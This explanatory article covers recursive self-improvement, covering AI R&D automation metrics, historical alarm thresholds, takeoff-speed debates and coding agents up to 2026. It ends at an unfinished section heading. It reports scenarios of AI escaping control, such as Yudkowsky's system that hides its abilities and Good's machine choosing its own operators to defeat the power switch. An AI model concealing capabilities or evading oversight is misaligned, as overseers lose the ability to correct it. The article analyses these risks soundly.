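# AI systems writing code for their successors: a threshold for alarm and what happened when it was reached

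## How an AI model is built and what recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Writers on AI risk have treated it as a reason for alarm since at least 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even cleverer machines. For most of the years since, no AI system could write a useful program, and the argument remained a thought experiment. By 2026, leading developers were reporting that their models wrote much or most of their new code, including code used to build the next models. Whether this is the process Good described depends on what building a model involves and which parts of that work AI systems now do.

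### From an idea to a finished model

A model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers write programs that set the weights by showing the model a stretch of text, comparing its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusting the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Training repeats this step across trillions of words. An AI system that writes code for its successor (a later model that it helps to design, code, train or test) therefore works mostly on the software used to build and test the new model, and does not edit its own weights directly.

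The work begins with choosing ideas. These may concern, for example, whether a technique might improve performance, how a model might behave on a new test, or what causes some behaviour (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*). A laboratory usually has more ideas than it has computing power to try, so ranking them is as important as having them.

The next step is to prepare the data and code. Developers collect text, remove duplicates and junk, and increasingly use an existing model to generate artificial examples. They also write the training script, the program that feeds the data to the model and spreads the calculation over many chips. They then test most ideas in small experiments, training one small model with the change and one without it, and comparing the two. These experiments take little compute but can mislead, because an improvement in a small model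 can vanish in a large one.

The ideas that survive go into the main training run, or pre-training, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Keeping the run going takes work, because chips fail and the model's error can rise sharply without warning. Chan and colleagues say that monitoring large runs relies on rules of thumb and improvised interventions.

Pre-training produces a model that continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers make it useful by training it further on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards the attempts that succeed. Much of the work on alignment, which means getting a model to act as people intend, also happens during post-training. The next stage is evaluation, in which testers measure what the model can do and probe it for dangerous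 abilities and bad conduct. The developer uses the results to decide whether to release the model and what to try next.

Real projects are less orderly than this. The research group Epoch AI considered sorting the work by training stage but decided against it, partly because tasks such as writing experiment code occur at every stage. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) instead sorts more than sixty tasks into six groups, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists as deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. These tasks together make up AI research and development. OpenAI notes that a failure at any point can hold up the entire loop, so writing code much faster does not necessarily make model development much faster.

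The work across these stages divides into engineering and research. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training, while research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. The two overlap in practice, because researchers usually have to write code to answer their questions.

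Jobs also differ in how much somebody else has already specified. Anthropic compares this to a career, in which a new employee repairs the export button because a colleague asked, a more experienced one finds out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic said in mid-2026 that Claude could find its own method for solving a vaguely stated engineering problem, and could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to choose, in both engineering and research.

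### Two senses of one term

In its weak sense, recursive self-improvement means any contribution by AI to building the next model, a standard developers met some time ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

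Recursive self-improvement, in its full sense, means that an AI system designs and builds its successor unaided, and the successor can do the same. Anthropic uses the term only in this sense, for an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says "We are not there yet".

Neither sense requires a single program that rewrites itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that AI improves the process that makes AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole organisation, including people, AI agents, automated tests and computers. It is a loop because the gains from one round add to the capacity for making gains in the next. Rising AI participation does not establish that this is happening. An agent that tidies up the data code has contributed to the next model, but that model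 may be no better at research than the last.

Companies define recursive self-improvement (RSI) differently. ABC News reports that some count any feedback from AI on the improvement of models, while others count only fully autonomous work. In June 2026, Anthropic was writing "not there yet". *RSI Is the New AGI*, however, quotes OpenAI as writing that month that it saw "early signs" of RSI in existing systems. In the longer quotation given by gentic.news, OpenAI explains the term as AI development "itself accelerated by AI". Both companies could be right, because they were using the term for different things. By September, OpenAI was also writing about "full RSI", which it did not yet know how to reach safely.

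Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, uses both meanings but distinguishes them in *Import AI 460* (Clark, 2026). In his "maximalist" version, an AI system can design its own successor autonomously. In his "prosaic" version, AI laboratories become more productive and the gains compound. Clark thinks the prosaic version has begun at Anthropic, though he calls the evidence suggestive and not conclusive, and he puts the chance of the maximalist version by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. The prosaic version is stricter than the weak sense, because a one-off saving of time would not qualify, but it still leaves people in charge of the work.

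This confusion has a long history. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collected the wording of 28 publications from Good onwards and found that most of the terms were coined once and never reused. To understand a claim that recursive self-improvement "has started", a reader needs to know which sense the speaker has in mind.

Many writers considered the loop dangerous because of its speed. If each better model shortens the work on the next, progress could outrun the people who are supposed to check it, and an AI system already works much faster than a person does. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the checking that AI research and development needs and the checking it gets. Automation could widen this gap because agents produce more code and experiments for people to review, while people lose the close knowledge of the system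 that lets them spot errors. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts also doubt that alignment would advance as fast as other abilities, and Anthropic itself raises the possibility that rare faults in today's models could compound as models build their successors. The Decoder recounts a related argument from Clark that an imperfect alignment method is less likely to hold the more generations it has to cover. If a method has a 99.9 percent chance of holding in each generation, independently of the others, the chance that it holds through fifty generations is 0.999^50, or about 95 percent, and through five hundred it is about 61 percent. Chan and colleagues allow that automation could also narrow the oversight gap by freeing researchers' time for review and by leaving more detailed records than human work does.

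### Code share, uplift, research share and full automation

Public argument about how far the loop has closed runs together four different quantities. An invented case helps to keep them apart.

An engineer wants to know whether a new mix of training data helps a small model, but the training script keeps crashing. Without AI, the project would take her eight hours: two to write the fix and six for everything else, from choosing the comparison to deciding whether to believe the result. She gives the fix to a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps without a person approving each one. She now spends only 15 minutes on the writing, but another 75 minutes reading and testing the agent's work. The agent wrote 190 of the 200 lines in the finished fix.

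Code share is the fraction of new code that an AI system writes. In this project it is 95 percent, compared with the more than 80 percent that Anthropic reported for itself in May 2026. If the agent also wrote 1,800 lines of charting tools that the engineer did not need, the code share would rise to 99.5 percent, but the project would finish no sooner. Anthropic concedes that counting lines measures quantity over quality.

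Uplift is how much more, or how much faster, people produce with AI than without it. The engineer's project now takes seven and a half hours instead of eight, an uplift of about 1.07. Even if the AI produced a flawless fix instantly and nobody needed to review it, the other six hours of work would remain, so the uplift could not exceed 8/6, or about 1.33. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The gain on a single task can be far larger. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude the problem, and in about two hours Claude tested one setting after another, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. The company estimates that this would normally take two to three days of work. However, it chose the case as an illustration, so the case is a poor guide to the average gain.

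The share of code that AI writes does not convert into uplift at a fixed rate. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a Redwood Research blog post, calls the conversion hard. An earlier post, quoted by a commenter on that blog, guessed that engineers whose AI tools wrote 90 percent of their code would less than double their productivity, because AI makes it easy to generate "lots of very low value code".

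Redwood Research distinguishes several things that an uplift claim such as "four times more productive" might mean. It could mean that a company gains as much from AI as it would if every employee did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. It could mean that the company gains as much as it would from having four times as many employees, which is a much smaller gain. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, in which case the benefit could still be modest if much of that work was not worth doing by hand.

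Even the strongest of these readings does not make AI progress four times faster, because experiments also need computing power. The post estimates the pace of research as

labour speed^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With staff working at four times the speed and no extra computing power, research goes a little over twice as fast. The post estimates that about a third of AI progress comes from using more computing power for training, which faster staff do not affect, so overall progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.75. The exponents are guesses. The post treats a labour exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible, which puts the overall speedup between roughly 1.3 and 2.1.

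Research share is the fraction of AI research and development tasks that AI carries out at a stated level of independence. Suppose the engineer's project has ten tasks, including choosing the question, preparing the data, repairing the script, watching the run and judging the result. The agent carried out one of them from a general request, so the research share at that level of independence is 10 percent.

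The research share depends heavily on the stated level. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 2, AI speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly drives. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the output. If the agent had also given level 2 help with five other tasks, the project's research share would be 10 percent at level 4 and 60 percent at level 2. A simple count also gives choosing the question the same weight as repairing the script.

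Full automation means that AI does all of the research and development, including choosing what to work on, with no human labour. The invented project is far from this, even though AI writes 95 percent of its code, because the engineer still asks the question and judges the answer. Der Spiegel (2026) reports a similar objection to Anthropic's real figure from an interviewee named Yang, who sees verification, meaning an AI system's ability to judge the quality of its own work, as the main gap on the way to autonomous systems.

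Fully automated research need not be fast at first. Cunningham's collection of definitions includes two from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can just barely keep a field going without people, and "supremacy" for the later point at which removing the people would raise output. Between the two, a laboratory could run without human staff but would do better with them. A large speed-up could also come before full automation. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, objected that the argument in an Anthropic risk report overlooked how much AI could accelerate research while people still did part of the work.

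## Early statements that AI designing AI would be the point for alarm

I. J. Good made his argument in a 1959 IBM research report, six years before the paper that later writers quote. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) reproduces the passage. Good wrote that people could set a good enough machine to work "designing an even better machine", and that an explosion would clearly follow. The machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He wrote that whether this led to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

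Three years later, Good (1962) outlined a sequence of steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably match a baby at many times the cost, and "the baby Newton" for a little more money. They would educate this machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good then expected an explosive development in science, far faster than any before it, and guessed that it would come in 1978.

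In Good's scenario, people still request the better machine, but what sets the moment apart is that they hand over the whole design. He also considered the case of a selfish machine unwilling to design its own replacement. As a political safeguard, he wanted there to be, sooner or later, only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

Good (1965) gave a more demanding definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention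 that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often drop that proviso, though Gizmodo prints it.

The abstract of Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he was not asking anyone to stop. By 1970 he was more guarded. In the passages that Muehlhauser quotes from that year, Good hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, and he proposed an association for the purpose. He also argued that nobody should rely on the power switch, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that in 1998 Good suspected that "survival" in his sentence about the survival of man should read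 "extinction".

### A machine that redesigns itself

In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described a "seed AI" built to understand its own design, change it, and use each change to make further ones. Programmers would help it early on. A seed AI had to understand its own workings only well enough for one improvement to make the next one easier, whereas Good's machine had to outdo every human expert before the explosion began.

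*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the research group Forethought, cites Yudkowsky's 2001 work for the term recursive self-improvement, but extends the term to cases in which people still do almost all of the work. Yudkowsky was worried about a process that no longer needed people. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* describes the threshold that he and others had in mind as the point where an AI begins to change so quickly that its creators can no longer alter its goals. If those goals conflict with human values, everyone is then in danger. Yudkowsky responded with a research programme on what he called Friendly AI, which he wanted done before anybody reached the threshold, by which point an alarm would be too late to help.

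In 2008 he compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each neutron leads on average to slightly fewer than one new neutron, the reaction dies away, and if it leads to slightly more than one, the reaction grows by itself. An AI's self-improvement would likewise grow if each improvement led to a larger further improvement. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* calls the comparison too simple, partly because a program that keeps rewriting itself could also accumulate bugs.

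Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, called this threshold the crossover in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined it as the point after which a system's further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by the work others do on it. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, describes it as the point at which a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs.

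The crossover does not require full automation, since "mainly" allows people to contribute a minority share. But writing most of the code falls far short of supplying most of the inputs, which also include chips, data and decisions about what to try. Some readers doubted that any project would reach the crossover. A commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* pointed out that promising projects attract more effort all the time, but none grows until it rivals the whole world as a source of its own improvements.

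In Bostrom's fast scenario, AI goes from human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days, which leaves no time to deliberate. He wanted researchers to solve the problem of controlling such a system beforehand, and did not offer the crossover as a signal for regulators to watch for.

### The requests for rules

In early 2015, some months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and was calling for governments to regulate what he called superhuman machine intelligence. One safeguard he proposed in *Machine intelligence, part 2* was to "require that self-improving software require human intervention to move forward on each iteration". Regulators might also confine development to computers with no network connection and require outside review of parts of the code. These safeguards would apply "beyond a certain checkpoint", which he did not specify.

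Altman's rule would have allowed AI systems to build their successors as long as a person was part of the process. A laboratory would comply if its staff approved each new model before it started work on the next. The rule would prohibit a chain of models that each built the next without human intervention. Altman expected such safeguards to work only against accidental errors, because people would always be the weak link, but he thought they were worth trying.

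Altman also proposed a lower threshold, at which governments would only observe. He wanted them to look for groups "either being aided by significant machine intelligence or training such an intelligence", but he did not define "significant". Of these early statements, this one comes closest to treating AI help as something to watch for in its own right. Under his proposal, companies would periodically show regulators their current capabilities without revealing their methods. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic six years later.

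In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich listed four abilities that an intelligence chain reaction would need. One was automated algorithm design, which researchers had already demonstrated several times and which he did not consider dangerous. He thought the danger lay in "reproduction with autonomy", where a system gives its creations the freedom and resources to run experiments and produce more powerful systems of their own. He knew of no system that had done this. He expected most of the new systems to fail, just as most new software fails the first time, but he could not rule out success after enough repetitions.

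In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 principles for AI. Altman and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed them. Under one principle, AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves recursively in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number should be subject to "strict safety and control measures", though it does not name any. The principle applies only to systems "designed" to do this. Developers design coding agents to write software for users, so a reader could fairly argue that the principle does not cover such an agent until somebody sets it to work on improving itself.

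Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested a more drastic response on the American television programme *This Week* in December 2024, saying that when a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it". He had just said that it would be dangerous when people can tell a computer to learn everything and do everything, so he probably had in mind a system running freely, not an assistant that helps with a training script. He said only that people should think about unplugging such a system, whereas scientists who met in Beijing that March had wanted no AI system to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

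### Whether code written under direction would have counted

A coding agent that takes instructions and hands back its work for review meets almost none of these conditions.

| Statement | What had to happen | Is AI coding under direction enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | A machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity | No |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 and 2008 | An AI redesigns itself, and each gain brings further gains | No |
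| Bostrom, 2014 | The system's own actions drive most of its improvement | Not by itself |
| Altman, 2015, on human intervention | Self-improving software passes an unstated checkpoint | No, if people approve each round |
| Altman, 2015, on monitoring | Significant machine intelligence aids a group | Possibly |
| Dietterich, in Edge, 2015 | An AI gives its creations autonomy and resources | No |
| Asilomar principle, 2017 | Developers design a system to improve itself recursively and rapidly | Probably not |
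| Schmidt, 2024 | A system can improve itself | Only in the weak sense of the term |

None of these early commentators named help with coding as the trigger for alarm. Dietterich considered something close to it but set it aside. Altman might have wanted governments to take an interest in it. Schmidt's condition is the most open to interpretation, because he spoke in a sentence or two and did not define his terms. AI systems had already met it before he spoke, if self-improvement is understood in the weak sense.

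The statements differ in what they require beyond AI writing code. Good required great ability but not independence, since his machine of 1962 designs its successor at people's request. Dietterich's condition is mostly about independence, and a fairly modest system could meet it if people were careless enough with resources. A company could therefore move closer to one writer's threshold without moving closer to another's. It could also have AI write all of its code without crossing any of the thresholds, as long as people chose the experiments and judged the results.

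Yudkowsky mentioned AI coding in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of online discussions published the year OpenAI released Codex, a model that wrote computer programs. He remarked that when early humans started to think deeply, they could not write code as well as Codex. He used the example to suggest that the first AI with broad, general intelligence might already have shallower skills far beyond anything our ancestors had. He treated writing code as one of the things a dangerous system would be able to do, not as what would make it dangerous.

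### Hanson's case for many small improvements

A threshold makes a good alarm only if somebody crosses it at a distinct moment. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued against expecting such a moment in a blog debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008, later collected as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly and leaves everyone else behind.

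Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool. Companies use tools to make other tools, and sometimes a set of tools can improve one another in a cycle. UberTool would spend millions on driving such a cycle, keep its main improvements for its own toolmakers, and reveal itself only when its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson said that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had been large enough to change the world's growth rate substantially. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

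Hanson thought the American engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. He had a head start in computing, and his team used its own tools to improve its tools, but they did not make the team radically productive, even at that job. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern tools would have helped Engelbart much.

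Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was incomplete because the tools helped the engineers but did not improve their brains, which did the inventing. He called the missing ingredient "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. In 2021 he made the same point about people in general, who cannot read their own source code, or copy themselves and experiment on the copies. Hanson was not sure he understood the term "recursivity", and he did not see why AIs should build up advantages faster than human teams with tools do.

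Coding agents fall between the two pictures. An agent that writes training scripts for engineers resembles one of Engelbart's tools, because people still come up with the ideas. Unlike a mouse, the agent can become a better inventor when someone trains a better model, and its scripts contribute to that training. Whether this closes Yudkowsky's gap depends on how much of the inventing the agent eventually does.

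Hanson also listed conditions that would let one competitor get far ahead of the others. Quality might depend on a few crucial choices, or each win might make the leader's next one easier. Leaked information and shared standards would narrow the gap, because rivals could copy the best design. He thought such leaks had kept the industrial revolution from having a single winner and would probably do the same in future. His view therefore implies that AI tools will speed up AI work at many companies at about the same time, without letting any one company get out of reach. *Superintelligence 6* reports that he later raised the same objection to Bostrom's book, doubting that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the world. According to the same guide, the writer Kevin Kelly thought that faster thinking would soon be held up by slower processes.

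### Christiano's forecast of a gradual arrival

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a different case for gradual change in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He expected AI to transform the world, possibly within years. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about what people would see first, arguing that somebody would have AI that is mediocre at improving itself before anyone had AI that is great at it.

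The argument is that developers want their systems to be useful at every stage, so they will build and sell a slightly worse version before the better one, and its effects will arrive first. If a company could raise a sum of money to train an AI powerful enough to take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could almost certainly have profited by raising half that sum for an AI that would only transform the world.

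Christiano made the claim testable by predicting that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. His essay takes 3 percent as normal, a rate at which doubling takes about 23 years. He therefore expected people to live through years of extraordinary growth before the most extreme period began. He added that incredibly powerful AI would arrive in a world where strange things were already happening and where "probably everyone is already freaking out".

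People who expect a sudden jump in AI ability often point out that human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build nuclear plants, so a small change in design seems to have produced an enormous change in ability. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness. Engineers do try to make AI useful, and a quality that people deliberately improve tends to rise more steadily than one that changes by accident. Yudkowsky answered that such jumps were still possible, as the example showed. Evolution had selected our ancestors for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting abilities also turned out to be good for building spaceships.

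He was especially impatient with the sentence about mediocre self-improvement. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he accepted that the mediocre version might come first but asked how long before, since it could be a month or an hour. He again argued from the chain reaction, where multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 look almost identical but produce completely different behavior. At 0.999, a single neutron leads to about a thousand neutrons in total before its line dies out, while at 1.001 the number keeps growing until something outside the reaction stops it.

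The comparison leaves out how long each round takes. At a factor of 1.001, a reaction needs about 693 rounds to double. If a round of AI improvement lasted an hour, the doubling would take 29 days, and if it lasted a month, nearly 58 years. Past the threshold, growth can therefore continue by itself, but it may be fast or slow at first. A sudden takeoff also requires short rounds or large gains in each one. In a related exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano said he expected no abrupt change of pace when AI took over from people, because its improvement would at first run on the same timescale as the human-driven work before it. Researchers could measure how well AI makes "further AI progress, without human input", and he expected the score to rise continuously.

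Yudkowsky doubted that any of this would show up in world output. He thought regulation and slow adoption would limit the economic effects of early systems, and he described a future in which growth stays at 5 percent a year until everybody suddenly dies. He also argued that a technology with 95 percent of the necessary ideas may not have even 10 percent of the effect. As an example, he said nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also argues that world output is overrated as a measure of how fast AI is taking off, so Christiano's test has been criticized separately from the forecast it was meant to settle.

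Yudkowsky also sketched how help with AI research might lead to disaster without causing alarm. A company uses an AI internally on a dozen experiments, where it tentatively helps build smaller AIs. The next generation works on its own design, with substantially better results. The excited staff give it ten times the computing power and debate whether to tell an outsider, but decide against it. The resulting system concludes that it should hide its abilities. Yudkowsky insisted that this was one possibility among many, and he offered it to show that a precursor could exist without the world noticing.

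AI-written code means different things under the two forecasts. Christiano expects early tools to save researchers a little time and later ones to save them more, with the progress taking years and happening in public view. Yudkowsky could acknowledge the same early tools without learning much about how near the threshold was. He had already said that, whatever happened, people would be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the final one.

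On timing, the record so far favours Christiano. Laboratories have used models to help build models for years, and by Anthropic's account no system yet designs its successor unaided. If present systems are at least mediocre at self-improvement, this record is hard to reconcile with a gap of a month between mediocre and great self-improvement. It does not settle how fast progress will be in the final stage, and Christiano never claimed to be certain about that. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an overview of the dispute, reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

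### No fire alarm

Even a gradual arrival would help only if people reacted to it. Christiano expected alarm to be widespread by the time AI became incredibly powerful. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, which had alarmed everyone in 2020, but governments had not done most of what he thought an alarmed person should do, such as building many more vaccine factories. He imagined AI developers seeing an early system avoid actions they would judge bad and mistaking this for good behaviour, when the system was only learning what they would notice.

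Yudkowsky had set out the general problem in October 2017, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. When students sat alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. When three sat together, someone reported it in only 38 percent of the groups. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported it 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky argued that people look to one another to find out whether there is an emergency, see the others looking calm, and hold back for fear of looking foolish.

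A fire alarm changes this, even though it is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. Everybody hears it and knows that the others have too, so nobody looks silly for walking out. Yudkowsky claimed that nothing would ever do this for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He accepted that there would be warning signs, but said that they would always be arguable and that no event would make it generally acceptable to say the time to act had come.

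Part of his evidence came from a conference that year, where he asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, he got only a couple of cautious answers. If experts cannot say what will remain impossible for two years, they are badly placed to announce that something decisive is two years away. Some people proposed waiting anyway because they thought the technology was too distant for useful work. He referred them to papers describing work researchers could begin at once, including one that Amodei co-wrote in 2016.

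He advised acting without an alarm. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reprinted his conclusion that the alternative is to wait until "it's too late to help much, in the best case". On this view, recursive self-improvement could not serve as the alarm either, even if carefully defined in advance, because people would disagree about whether it had begun. OpenAI and Anthropic did give different answers in June 2026, though largely because they defined the term differently.

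The AI researcher Katja Grace disputed the essay's premise in 2021. She argued that people respond to many dangers without a fire alarm, often by discussing ambiguous evidence until enough of them are convinced. If she is right, disagreement about whether the loop has started need not prevent a response, though it could slow it. The essay's claim is also hard to test. A strong public reaction to some event would count against it, but a weak one might mean only that the event was not very alarming.

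## From code completion to coding agents, 2021 to 2025

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, released a preview of Copilot on 29 June 2021. It ran on Codex, the OpenAI model that Yudkowsky mentioned that year. As a programmer typed, Copilot suggested the next line or a whole function, which the programmer could accept by pressing a key or ignore by continuing to type. Copilot did not run the code, so the programmer had to check whether a suggestion worked. The Next Web's *GitHub introduces an AI pal to help you code better* (2021) called it an autocompletion tool. SiliconANGLE's *GitHub's new Copilot programming assistant uses AI to generate code* (2021) compared it with editor features that correct misplaced semicolons, and described it as a far more sophisticated way to save developers time.

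GitHub said in June 2022 that Copilot was writing nearly 40 percent of the code in files where it was switched on, in popular languages such as Python. By February 2023 the company was reporting an average of 46 percent across all languages. Both figures cover only people who had chosen to use Copilot, and they include lines that Copilot finished after the programmer had already decided what they should do.

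ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, let people ask for a whole piece of code in ordinary English. The user copied the answer into a file, ran it, and pasted any error message back into the chat. This worked well for short, self-contained programs, but repairing a large existing program was much harder. Claude 2 had the best initial score, about 2 percent, on SWE-bench, a test that researchers built in late 2023 from real problems reported on GitHub. According to Clark's *Import AI 455*, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 93.9 percent by the spring of 2026.

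Large companies then began to publish the share of code that AI wrote across their whole workforce. AI was generating about 25 percent of Google's internal code by late 2024, according to *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that engineers reviewed and accepted this code. In April 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put his company's figure at about 30 percent, and Salesforce gave a similar figure (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*).

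### Agents that run what they write

Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. A user describes a task, and Claude Code searches the project's files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. This replaced the copying, running and pasting that chatbot users had done by hand. Other companies built similar products, including OpenAI, which launched one that May and reused the name Codex.

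Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, told Nolan in January 2026 that his team had begun trying it inside the company about a year earlier, and that "it just immediately took off". Users still steered it a good deal. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers that August and examined records of how they used the tool. Over the previous six months, the number of actions Claude Code completed before it needed human input had risen from about ten to about twenty. Building new features had grown from 14 to 37 percent of its use, and designing or planning code from 1 to 10 percent.

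More than half of those surveyed said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. They gave Claude tasks that were easy to check, dull or unimportant, and mostly kept the high-level design work. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might suggest, with a problem that only someone with experience would notice.

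### The forecast of 90 percent

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, on 10 March 2025. When its president asked him what AI would do to jobs, Amodei used programming as his example. He expected a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

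The window for 90 percent therefore ran from June to September 2025, and the more tentative statement about essentially all code referred to March 2026. Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He thought AI would make them more productive as long as they were needed for these tasks, but he expected that "eventually all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems".

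Fortune (2025) described this as a bold prediction that could kill thousands of software development jobs. In its photo caption, Fortune omitted Amodei's "may" and stated that AI would be writing all code within a year.

The deadline passed in September. A few weeks later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged the forecast wrong even on the charitable reading that it applied only to Anthropic. The post estimated that AI wrote about half the lines merged into Anthropic's shared code, and about 90 percent on a minority of teams. Counting throwaway scripts as well would have brought the company-wide figure closer to 90 percent than to 50. These estimates rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders could not check them, and Anthropic had not published a precise figure.

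Amodei judged the forecast differently. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and that people thought his forecast had been wrong because the company had not fired 90 percent of its engineers. Soon afterwards he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. Redwood Research objected less to the missed date than to how he defended the forecast, since journalists had reasonably reported the first half of his answer.

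The forecast was far from accurate for the industry as a whole. Nolan cites a January 2026 study in *Science*, which found that AI wrote about 29 percent of the Python functions that American programmers posted on GitHub, and a smaller share in other countries. *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months* reached a similar conclusion in March 2026, though it relied on the Google and Microsoft figures, which were by then nine months to well over a year old.

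At Anthropic, the forecast looks more premature than wrong. Redwood Research thought 90 percent would take nine to fifteen months from the date of the forecast. Ten months in, an Anthropic spokesperson gave Nolan a company-wide range of 70 to 90 percent. Cherny put it at "pretty much 100%" and said he had not written any code himself for more than two months. Within months of the missed deadline, it was clear that AI coding had not stalled.

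At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that AI might be six to twelve months from handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish, including many of the tasks he had left to programmers in his earlier forecast.

### METR's time horizon

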